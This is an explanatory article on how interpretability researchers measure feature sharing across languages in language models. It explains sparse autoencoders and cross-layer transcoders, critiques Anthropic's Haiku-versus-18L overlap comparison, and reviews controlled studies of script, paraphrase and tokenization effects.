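# Measuring the share of features that language models use across languages

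## Features, sparse dictionaries and what "shared across languages" can mean

A large language model handles many languages with a single set of weights, and nobody designs separate parts of it for French or Chinese. Researchers have therefore asked whether the model processes "small", "petit" and "小" through separate parts or common ones. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks as they run, offers a way to measure this. Researchers break the model's internal activity into many components called features, run a text and its translation through the model, and count the features that respond to both.

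The best-known result of this kind comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which found more overlap between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, than in a smaller model. Anthropic summed up the work by writing that Claude sometimes thinks in a conceptual space common to several languages. The meaning of such a comparison depends on how the researchers obtain the features, how they decide that a feature has responded, and which sense of "shared" they use.

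### Tokens, layers and activation vectors

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and generates one new token at a time. It computes each new token using a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position using simple units called neurons. For every token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads these numbers and updates them by adding its output.

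An activation vector is the list of numbers at one place in the model, for one token at one layer. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, is the main model studied in *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026). It has 34 layers and a residual stream 2,560 numbers wide, so a paragraph of 100 tokens produces 3,400 residual-stream vectors of 2,560 numbers each.

Neurons are a poor unit for counting what a model shares across languages, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A count of neurons that respond to both English and Korean would include this one, although nothing suggests that the English and Korean passages had any content in common. Interpretability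 researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are an even weaker choice, because there is little reason to expect them to line up with concepts, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out.

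This view has its critics. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned features that most researchers prefer, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) is motivated by Cammarata's proposal that much apparent polysemanticity is generalization across related patterns. If he is right, some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have a single unusual but coherent function, and counting them would make more sense than it now seems to. Most work on sharing across languages has avoided neurons, and Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*,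 give superposition as their reason for doing so.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a finished language model. Its encoder turns a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers into a much longer list $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*:

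$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training determines the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Feature $i$ is the direction in activation space given by column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active on this token. If only features 12, 90 and 4,071 are active, with strengths 5, 2 and 0.5, the rebuilt vector is $b_{\text{dec}} + 5d_{12} + 2d_{90} + 0.5d_{4071}$.

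The training objective has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty $S$ on lists that are not sparse, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up for sparsity. Neither term refers to meaning or language, so it is an empirical finding that many of the resulting features match something a person can name. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of this in a transformer with a single layer. According to Anthropic's announcement of the work, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features.

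### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

SAEs differ mainly in the choice of $\sigma$ and $S$, and the choice decides which features count as active.

Bricken and colleagues used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, together with an L1 penalty, the sum of all the feature strengths. The penalty depends on how strong the active features are as well as how many there are, so the SAE systematically underestimates how active its features are. ReLU also lets through every positive score, however small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the example of a feature whose raw score (the encoder's output before $\sigma$) is high when the feature is present and low, but not always below zero, when it is absent. In a comparison between languages, these weak false activations can put a feature on both languages' lists when it belongs on neither.

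The TopK function keeps the $k$ highest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI adopted it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) because it lets researchers set the number of active features directly and needs no penalty, so the objective is just the reconstruction error. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of active features, so with $k = 32$ a comma gets as many as a technical term.

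JumpReLU gives every feature its own threshold $\theta_i$. A raw score above the threshold passes unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. The penalty is simply $\lambda$ times the number of active features. That number changes in whole steps, so for any single token a small shift in $\theta_i$ usually changes nothing, and ordinary training would get no signal about which way to move the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get round this by working with the loss averaged over many tokens, whose slope is

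$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature's raw score, $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of raw scores at the threshold, $I_i$ is the accuracy lost by silencing the feature on a borderline token, and $\lambda$ is the penalty avoided by silencing it. Training raises the threshold when the average $I_i$ for borderline activations is below $\lambda$ and lowers it when the average is above $\lambda$. The average is taken over the training texts, so if those are mostly English, English tokens mostly set the threshold that later determines whether the feature "fires" in Chinese.

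### Dictionary width and L0

The width $M$ of a trained dictionary is the number of features it contains, and its L0 is the average number of features active on one token.

Dictionaries vary greatly in width. Qian and Scherrer used SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 features on the same model, while Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. The stated width can overstate the number of usable features, because some go dead during training and never fire again. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier SAE with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive. They also found that, at a fixed number of active features, larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Using dictionaries of equal width therefore does not put models of different sizes on a comparable basis. Widening a dictionary also changes what its features are, through feature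 splitting.

L0 is partly a researcher's choice. Public collections often include several SAEs for the same layer, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the one with L0 closest to 100 at each layer. TopK fixes L0 at $k$, but under JumpReLU L0 can drift from its target. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), random noise in the raw scores lowered L0 to 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings, against a target of 256.

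No dictionary captures everything in the vectors it rebuilds. Qian and Scherrer measured how closely the rebuilt vector matched the original at the last token of a prompt, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama-3.1-8B. Any count of features, shared or otherwise, leaves out whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild, and the amount left out differs from model to model.

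### The cross-layer transcoder

Anthropic's comparison uses a relative of the SAE called a transcoder. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced it, a transcoder reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, whereas an SAE rebuilds its own input. It therefore serves as a wider, sparser stand-in for the MLP. In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $a^{\ell'}$ for the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, which come from a JumpReLU encoder, the prediction for layer $\ell$ is $\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$. Training minimizes the error summed over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to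 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 300,000 to 10 million on an 18-layer model, with on the order of a hundred features active per token. Overlap "at layer 10" of a CLT means overlap among the features that read from layer 10, although their effects spread through the rest of the model. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, built an open version and sampled its training vectors evenly from five languages, because a dictionary trained mostly on one language would be biased toward it.

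### The active set and the Jaccard overlap

With a dictionary, the researcher can reduce each text to an active set, the set of features that count as active on it. For a single token, this needs only a threshold. A text with many tokens also needs a rule for combining them. Lindsey and colleagues include a feature in the set if it activates anywhere in the paragraph.

The usual way to compare two active sets $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard overlap, also known as intersection over union:

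$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a sentence activates 10 features in English and 10 in its French translation, with 4 features in both sets. The union has 10 + 10 − 4 = 16 features, so the Jaccard overlap is 4/16 = 0.25. It is also correct to say that 40 percent of the English features are shared, since 4 of the 10 also fire in French, but the Jaccard overlap is the stricter measure. A value of 0.25 is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between unrelated texts, so Lindsey and colleagues measured that too.

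### What "shared" can mean

The Jaccard calculation counts a feature as shared if it fires on both versions of the same text. Lindsey and colleagues applied this to paragraphs with French and Chinese translations. This definition ties sharing to particular content, but it requires only that the feature fire on both versions, so a feature that responds to paragraph breaks would also count as shared.

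Other researchers call a feature shared if it fires on texts in many languages, whether or not the texts are translations of each other. Harrasse and colleagues count the sequences in each language on which a feature is active and turn the counts into an entropy score, which is 0 when the feature fires in a single language and 1 when it fires equally often in all five. A feature could score 1 without ever firing on both a sentence and its translation. Criteria of this kind can also have a narrower target. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports 503 "language-shared" features out of 2 million in Llama 3.2 1B, or about 0.025 percent. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) explains that the method used, SAE-LAPE, is an entropy test for features associated with languages, so the 0.025 percent does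 not estimate how much of the model responds to meaning shared across languages. The 2025 paper also computes a Jaccard similarity, but it compares the lists of language-associated features for whole languages, so it measures how related two languages look rather than how much a text and its translation have in common.

The most demanding sense of "shared" is that a feature has the same function in both languages, which only an intervention can establish. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a prompt about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they suppressed the features for "antonym" and inserted features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language, though they had to amplify the new features to six times their normal strength. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*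 (2025) covers grammatical number, gender and tense in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, where removing only the multilingual features cut a classifier's performance to near chance across languages.

A feature that fires in both languages does not necessarily play the same role in each. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for features that mark the start of a translation in Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. They amplified and suppressed features that recurred across languages, and concluded that recurrence can overstate how far a feature's role carries over. One feature in each model behaved consistently across 23 language settings, improving translations when amplified and harming them when removed. Qian and Scherrer found that a small set of features in the later layers of Gemma 3 4B captured the difference between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish almost completely,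 yet changing those features at the last token did not switch the output language.

Published percentages mix these senses, sometimes within a single study. For the "opposite of small" prompts, Lindsey and colleagues report that 20 of the 27 features (74 percent) in the groups they had labelled multilingual were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 (37 percent) appeared in all three pruned attribution graphs, which are diagrams that keep just the features with a substantial influence on the answer. Both percentages are shares of a hand-picked group, not of all the model's features. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) compares several measures on ten languages and has to account for disagreement among them. It checks the measures against how well a model carries a skill from one language to another, but does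 not treat even that as ground truth.

Anthropic's researchers reported that the larger of two models shares more of its features across languages. Each step of the measurement, from the choice of texts to the overlap formula, could have produced that difference even if both models represent meaning in the same way.

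## Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model

The "opposite of small" prompts are one of the case studies that Lindsey and colleagues highlight, and they call these cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". To see whether other prompts also shared features across languages, they looked at three more short prompts in English, French and Chinese, about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. For each prompt, a small group of features was active in all three languages. These features made up only 0.8 to 2.6 percent of the nodes in the attribution graph, but 10 to 58 percent of the paths through the graph passed through them.

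Short factual completions are probably the easiest place to find processing that doesn't depend on language, and the researchers also chose which features to display in these examples. They therefore ran a broader test on whole paragraphs, counting every active feature. Anthropic's comparison between the two models comes from this test, which appears under the heading "How General are Multilingual Features?"

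### The procedure

Lindsey and colleagues reason that if the same features activate on a text and its translation, but not on unrelated texts, the model must represent the input "in a format that is unified across languages".

Anthropic's researchers took paragraphs on a diverse range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. A feature is in the active set for a version of a paragraph if it fires anywhere in the text, so one that fires weakly on a single token counts as much as one that fires strongly on every token. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, the researchers computed the Jaccard overlap between the two active sets. The original and its two translations form three pairs, so each paragraph gives three overlap values at each layer.

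The baseline applies the same formula to unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, such as an English paragraph about volcanoes and a Chinese paragraph about tax law. Some features fire on almost any text, so even unrelated paragraphs have some overlap. If a translated pair scored 0.20 at some layer and an unrelated pair scored 0.05 (invented numbers), the shared content would account for at most 0.15 of the translated pair's score.

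Higher overlap between translations than between unrelated paragraphs does not necessarily come from shared meaning, because translations often keep dates, figures and people's names unchanged, while unrelated paragraphs usually have different ones. A feature that responds to the string "1912" would add to the overlap between translations without adding to the baseline from unrelated paragraphs. English and French share more of this surface material than either shares with Chinese, so overlap with Chinese is better evidence of shared meaning.

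Lindsey and colleagues do not state how many paragraphs they used, how long the paragraphs were or which Claude model translated them. The length matters because, under the "active anywhere" rule, more features count as active in a longer text.

### What the researchers found at each depth

Lindsey and colleagues report that features at the beginning and end of the models are highly language-specific, while those in the middle are more language-agnostic. They connect this with the hypothesis that early layers assemble tokens into words and concepts, and late layers turn concepts back into tokens. A Chinese sentence and its English translation have different tokens, so little overlap would be expected at either end.

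Work outside Anthropic gives some support to the later part of this pattern. Harrasse and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of languages and studied them with their own cross-layer transcoders. They also found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific decoding emerging in later layers.

A feature's layer in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) does not always match the layer where the model does the corresponding computation. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of dictionary on a prompt that asks for the country that goes with Copenhagen. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a seven-step path of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed all of them into features at layer 1. A plot of overlap against depth would therefore show those features spread over several layers with the per-layer transcoders, but all near the start with the CLT. *Cross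 Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, the write-up of a one-week research sprint, describes CLT features that skip steps of the computation. It also offers preliminary evidence that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models. The height of the overlap curve in the middle layers may therefore depend partly on the type of dictionary.

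The overlap measure also can't show whether one language has a special place in the model. Intersection over union is the same whichever language is listed first, and it counts only whether a feature fires, so a model with no preference for English could produce the same overlap as Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues argue separately that English does have a special place. In Haiku, the multilingual features have stronger direct connections to English output words, while output in other languages relies more on features specific to a word in a given language. They conclude that the representation is multilingual but has English as its default output.

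### What they found about the two models

Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku "exhibits a higher degree of generalization" than the smaller model, and that the improvement is especially notable for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the two pairs that do not share an alphabet. They show the overlap values only as curves in a figure with three panels, one for each pair of languages.

Each panel has a curve and a baseline for Haiku and for the smaller model. The horizontal axis gives depth as a fraction of the whole model, from 0 to 1, so models with different numbers of layers fit on one scale. The highest number on the vertical axis is 0.3. Lindsey and colleagues add in the caption that both models share more between English and French than between the more distant languages, and that the gap between the models is smaller for English and French.

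Unless the curves rise far above the highest number on the vertical axis, the overlap stays below one half everywhere, even in Haiku's middle layers. In that case, most of the features active on either of two translations are active on only one of them. Some difference is expected, since the model has to keep track of each language's grammar and wording. But the low overlap fits Anthropic's cautious statement that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a shared conceptual space better than it fits the idea that Claude converts everything into one common code.

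The smaller model may just be worse at Chinese, which could also explain the pattern across language pairs. If it had seen little Chinese in training, or had learned it poorly, Chinese text would activate fewer of the features that the same content activates in English, and the overlap would be low for both pairs that include Chinese. Sharing would still rise with ability, but model size would matter only insofar as it improved the model's Chinese. Testing how well each model understands the translated paragraphs would help to separate the two explanations, but Lindsey and colleagues report no such test alongside the overlap results.

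### "More than twice the proportion"

The best-known number from this experiment comes from Anthropic's announcement, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published on the same day as the paper. Anthropic wrote that Haiku was "sharing more than twice the proportion of its features between languages" compared with a smaller model. It gave no overlap values, and did not say which layer or pair of languages the factor refers to, or whether it is an average.

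The sentence's source is much more likely to be the paragraph experiment, where Lindsey and colleagues compare Haiku with a smaller model, than the "opposite of small" prompts described just before it. They present their analysis of those prompts as a study of Haiku alone. Their account of the paragraph experiment's results doesn't include a factor of two, so the text doesn't show which layer, language pair or average the number comes from.

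According to the caption, the gap between the two models' overlap is smaller for English and French than for the two pairs that include Chinese, and the smaller model's overlap is higher. The ratio of Claude 3.5 Haiku's overlap to the smaller model's equals 1 plus the gap divided by the smaller model's overlap, so it must be lower for English and French. A factor above two therefore most likely describes the pairs that include Chinese, or an average raised by those pairs.

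It is also unclear whether the raw overlap doubled or the overlap after subtracting a baseline. If Haiku had an overlap of 0.16, the smaller model 0.10, and both a baseline of 0.04, the raw ratio would be 1.6, but subtracting the baseline would leave 0.12 and 0.06, a ratio of 2. The phrase "proportion of its features" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the shared fraction of one text's features instead of the Jaccard overlap. If two texts activate equally many features and their Jaccard overlap is $J$, the shared fraction is $2J/(1+J)$. Doubling $J$ from 0.10 to 0.20 then raises the shared fraction from about 18 percent to 33 percent, which is slightly less than double.

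Anthropic also wrote that "the shared circuitry increases with model scale". This goes further than the measurement in two ways. A circuit is a set of features together with the connections between them, while the experiment counts only which features fire. "Increases with model scale" also describes a trend, and a comparison of two models is very weak evidence of one. The paper has the same problem with scale, since Lindsey and colleagues write that multilingual features make up an increasing fraction of the model's representations "with scale". The technology news site The Decoder later reported the result as a general statement that larger models show greater conceptual overlap across languages than smaller ones.

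Anthropic concluded that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it when speaking another. This is plausible, and shared features would help explain it. But the overlap experiment did not test it, because nobody taught either model a fact in one language and then asked about it in another.

### The smaller model and its dictionaries

Lindsey and colleagues label the other model "Smaller 18L model" in their figure legend. This matches the 18-layer transformer that Ameisen and colleagues study in the companion paper and abbreviate to 18L. They describe it as small but give no parameter count, so the difference in size between the two models is unknown. The 18-layer model is a research model that was only pretrained, meaning that it learned to predict text from a large collection of documents, whereas Anthropic also finetuned Haiku for use as an assistant.

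The two models had separate dictionaries, and Anthropic trained them under different conditions. The figures below, from Ameisen and colleagues, are for the largest CLT on each model.

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features across all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average features active per token (L0) | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Tokens used to train the dictionary | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
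| Type of training text | pretraining data | pretraining and finetuning data |
| Sparsity penalty as the dictionary grows | constant | increased |

These may not be the dictionaries used for the overlap figure. Lindsey and colleagues say they use a CLT with 30 million features in their paper, which presumably covers Haiku's curves. They do not identify the smaller model's dictionary, and Ameisen and colleagues trained several of different widths for that model. Lindsey and colleagues also do not state the L0 or reconstruction error of either dictionary alongside the overlap results.

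The choice of dictionary size could matter a good deal, because features in a larger dictionary tend to be narrower. Ameisen and colleagues show this with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". They looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be, and found none. Features also appeared to become less general as the dictionary grew. If the same happens across languages, a wider dictionary should lower the overlap, since one feature for a concept may be replaced by several that each cover only some contexts or languages. Haiku had the wider dictionary, so this effect alone would lower its overlap relative to the smaller model's, which makes the gap Anthropic found more impressive.

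The opposite bias is also possible. A larger model has more to represent, and Haiku's 30 million features left almost twice as much unexplained as the smaller model's 10 million. Relative to what the model contains, Haiku's dictionary may therefore be coarser than the smaller model's, with broader features that overlap more easily. Also, if the 21.7 percent that Haiku's dictionary fails to capture is mostly rare, language-specific detail, the features it does capture will make the model look more multilingual than it is. The published numbers are not enough to determine which bias is larger.

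Because the two models differ in L0, their sets of active features probably differ in size too. At the rates in the table, a 100-token paragraph would produce about 23,500 feature activations in Haiku and 8,800 in 18L, counting repeats and adding up all the layers. Larger sets can overlap more by chance. The researchers rightly plotted a separate baseline for each model, but they didn't print the values, so readers have to estimate from the curves how much of the gap remains after subtracting the baselines.

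Even with identical dictionary settings, this comparison would not isolate the effect of model size, because Haiku has been finetuned and 18L has not, and Haiku's dictionary was trained partly on finetuning data. Ameisen and colleagues do not report how much of the dictionaries' training text is in each language, so it is unclear whether either dictionary is biased toward English.

### What a repeat of the experiment would need

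English, French and Chinese are a narrow sample of the world's languages, and all three are well represented in training text. The result might differ for Swahili or Bengali, where a model has fewer examples from which to learn a common representation. Claude's translations of the paragraphs add uncertainty because they may follow the English closely or use phrasing especially familiar to another Claude model such as Haiku. The "active anywhere" rule is one of several reasonable choices, and the researchers report no results under a stricter one.

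The study by Harrasse and colleagues doesn't fill these gaps, because it varies the mixture of training languages and does not repeat the comparison between Haiku and 18L. Outsiders cannot rerun Anthropic's experiment exactly without the weights of both models, which they can't access, but they can run the same procedure on open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, has announced open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, along with a library from the research group EleutherAI for training new ones. Comparing those two models would take little compute, but Llama comes from Meta and Gemma from Google, so any difference could reflect the developers' training choices as much as model size.

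Comparing two sizes of the same model would be better. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take roughly 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. The comparison would still need several dictionary widths for each model, to show whether the gap persists when the dictionaries change, and printed overlap values for every layer and language pair.

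## The parallel texts: translation, script and topic

The overlap between the features a model uses for a text and for its translation depends on more than what the texts mean. Names and dates that stay the same in translation can raise the overlap, while a translator's rephrasing, or a tokenizer that splits one version into many more tokens than the other, can lower it. Some of these effects are about equally strong in a small and a large model, and others are not.

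### Names, punctuation and topic

A name can raise the overlap even when the translation writes it in another script. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* examines a German sentence that a feature-based language identifier mistook for Russian. The sentence gives a woman's name, Olga Alexandrowna Girja, in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and one feature in layer 10 fired on pieces of the name in both scripts. This feature would count as shared between a German biography and its Russian translation. Counting it is not exactly a mistake, because recognizing a name is part of understanding a text, but a feature that fires on names in general is no evidence that the model represents the rest of the biography in a common form.

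Cognates and borrowed words have a similar effect between languages that share an alphabet. "Transport" is the same string in English and French, so it may well be the same token, and a feature tied to that token will fire on both versions of the text.

Punctuation also contributes. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) had five open models solve school maths problems in six languages, then examined the features most consistently active across languages. Some fired on punctuation at the end of a sentence, and others on the verb that introduces the answer. These features are shared across languages, but they reflect the layout of a worked solution and would presumably fire on almost any solved problem.

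Subtracting the overlap between unrelated texts removes features that fire on nearly everything, but it doesn't separate a text's topic from its specific content. An English news report about a flood in New Orleans will share features for flooding, damage and rescue with its Chinese translation, but it would also share them with a Chinese report about a different flood. If the unrelated text is a recipe, subtracting its overlap leaves in everything that flood reports have in common, along with the general style of news writing. A stricter control would be a different text on the same topic and in the same genre.

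### Literal and free translation

A translator who keeps the source's word order and sentence breaks produces a text closer to it than a native writer would, which probably raises the feature overlap, while a free translation lowers it. Researchers can use Serbian to estimate the size of these effects, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a fixed mapping converts one into the other without changing any words.

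Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared 30 Serbian sentences in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, using SAEs for five sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The Jaccard overlap between the two versions of a sentence averaged 0.58. It fell to 0.47 when one version was a paraphrase, and was 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Rewording therefore removed 0.11 of the 0.30 gap between matching and unrelated sentences, or more than a third of the overlap due to shared content. The texts were a weak point of this study, because the sentences had only 7 to 13 words in English, Google Translate produced the Serbian, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed it.

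### Karne's controlled comparison

A few months later, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) introduced a much more carefully constructed set of texts, the closest thing to a controlled experiment on what causes the overlap between languages.

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a benchmark of professionally translated sentences, with roughly 100 each from news, children's non-fiction and travel writing. Each sentence appears in English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic, and he transliterated the Serbian to get a Latin version. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English, with instructions to change the vocabulary and structure but keep the meaning, names and numbers, and then translated the paraphrase into Russian and Serbian. Karne also paired every sentence with an unrelated one in the same language and script whose length differed by at most three words. Four language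 versions of 300 sentences in three conditions (original, paraphrased and unrelated) make 3,600 texts.

Two native speakers of each language checked the paraphrases. Each judged whether the paraphrase kept the meaning and read naturally in 200 sentence pairs, 100 of which were shared between them. They accepted 96.0 percent of the English paraphrases, 90.7 percent of the Russian and 70.7 percent of the Serbian without changes, and corrected the rest, usually by changing one to three words.

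The Serbian result is a reason for caution about machine translation. The validators found errors in meaning in 74 of the 300 Serbian paraphrases, although all 300 had passed an automatic check for similarity of meaning. They found 10 such paraphrases in Russian. Anthropic had Claude translate its paragraphs into French and Chinese, where the error rate is probably closer to the Russian one. The same procedure would be riskier for Swahili or Bengali.

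Karne ran all the texts through Gemma-3-27B, the largest model in the family. At every layer, he recorded which features of a 16,384-feature SAE were active at the final token, then computed the Jaccard overlap of these sets between pairs of texts chosen to differ in particular ways. The values below are averages over all layers.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
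| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

When only the meaning stayed the same, the overlap was three times as high as for unrelated sentences, and it peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. At layer 31, an average text had about 22 active features. With sets of that size, an overlap of 0.39 means about 12 shared features, and an overlap of 0.13 means about 5.

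Even within English, rewording a sentence leaves an overlap of only 0.63, so we should not expect a translation to come close to 1. By that standard, an overlap of 0.39 is substantial.

More features stay active when all three properties change at once than the separate losses would suggest. With active sets of equal size, Jaccard overlaps of 0.73, 0.63 and 0.50 mean that 84, 77 and 67 percent of one text's features are also active on the other. If each change removed features independently, about 43 percent would remain after all three, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.28. Karne measured 0.39. Probably the same features drop out whichever property changes, while others stay active throughout. The estimate is rough because the language figure comes from Serbian and Russian, while the combined figure comes from English and Russian. Some of the features that stay active must also be ones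 that fire on unrelated sentences.

Karne's figure of 0.50 for Serbian and Russian is probably higher than a pair such as English and Chinese would give, because Serbian and Russian are related Slavic languages with many similar words. The comparison that keeps "only meaning" also keeps the numbers, which Claude was instructed to preserve, and often the final token, since written sentences usually end in a full stop in both English and Russian. The figure of 0.13 for unrelated sentences already includes the effect of full stops, but not the effect of shared numbers.

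The broad pattern held when Karne changed the width and sparsity of the dictionary, used smaller Gemma models, and switched to Llama-3.1-8B. The absolute values were less consistent, and in Llama the average overlap between the two Serbian scripts was 0.48 instead of 0.73.

### Script and tokenization

A tokenizer usually has long pieces for common English words and shorter pieces for text that is rarer in its training data. With Gemma's tokenizer, an average FLORES+ sentence in Karne's set takes about 26 tokens in English, 36 in Russian, 45 in Serbian Cyrillic and 40 in the Latin version of the same Serbian text. If the model has to assemble words from more pieces, it may reach the meaning later or less reliably, and the overlap with English could fall for that reason alone.

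To test for this, Karne took the 300 Serbian sentences in both scripts and compared the difference in token count with the overlap in features. Sentences with a larger difference had slightly lower overlap (correlation −0.17), but token count explained only about 3 percent of the variance. It had no detectable relationship with the number of active features.

That result covers a narrow case, because the two Serbian versions differ by about 5 tokens on average, whereas English and Serbian Cyrillic differ by about 19. Karne also counted features only at the final token, while under Anthropic's "active anywhere" rule each extra token gives a feature another chance to enter the active set. Tokenization could therefore matter more in Anthropic's experiment than in Karne's.

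Script also has a separate effect in the later layers. Karne selected features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, and whose automatically written descriptions named a topic. He then measured how often these features failed to fire on the Serbian version. At layer 16, the rate was 21 percent in both scripts. At layer 53, it was 26 percent in Latin letters and 35 percent in Cyrillic, although the sentences differed only in script. Karne suggests that the model was trained on less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin letters, which fits an estimate that about 70 percent of Serbian usage is in Latin script.

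### Why romanized text gives a different answer

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues changed the script of many more languages in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* and reached what looks like the opposite result. They took FLORES+ sentences in nine languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, including Hindi, Russian and Chinese, and rewrote them in Latin letters with a standard transliteration program. For some languages they made a second romanized version without diacritics, the accents and other marks added to letters. They then listed the language-associated features separately for the native and romanized texts and compared the lists.

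The Jaccard overlap between the native and romanized lists was typically below 0.3. Overlap with English was close to zero, so the romanized text was not simply activating English features. In Llama 3.2 1B, even removing the diacritics replaced most of the features on a list. Verma and colleagues found the same fragmentation in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B and concluded that language models process different scripts through "disjoint latent spaces".

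Most of the disagreement with Karne probably comes from which features the two studies count. A feature was listed as language-associated only if it was active in at least 98 percent of the example sentences in some language and on at least 10 percent of the tokens. A feature for floods or airports can't meet that condition, because few sentences are about those topics. The features that meet it respond to something found in nearly every sentence of a language, such as its letters or most common words, which romanization changes. Karne counted every feature active at the end of a sentence, including those for its content. Both results would be correct if the features that identify Hindi text depend almost entirely on the Devanagari script while the features for its content carry over to romanized text.

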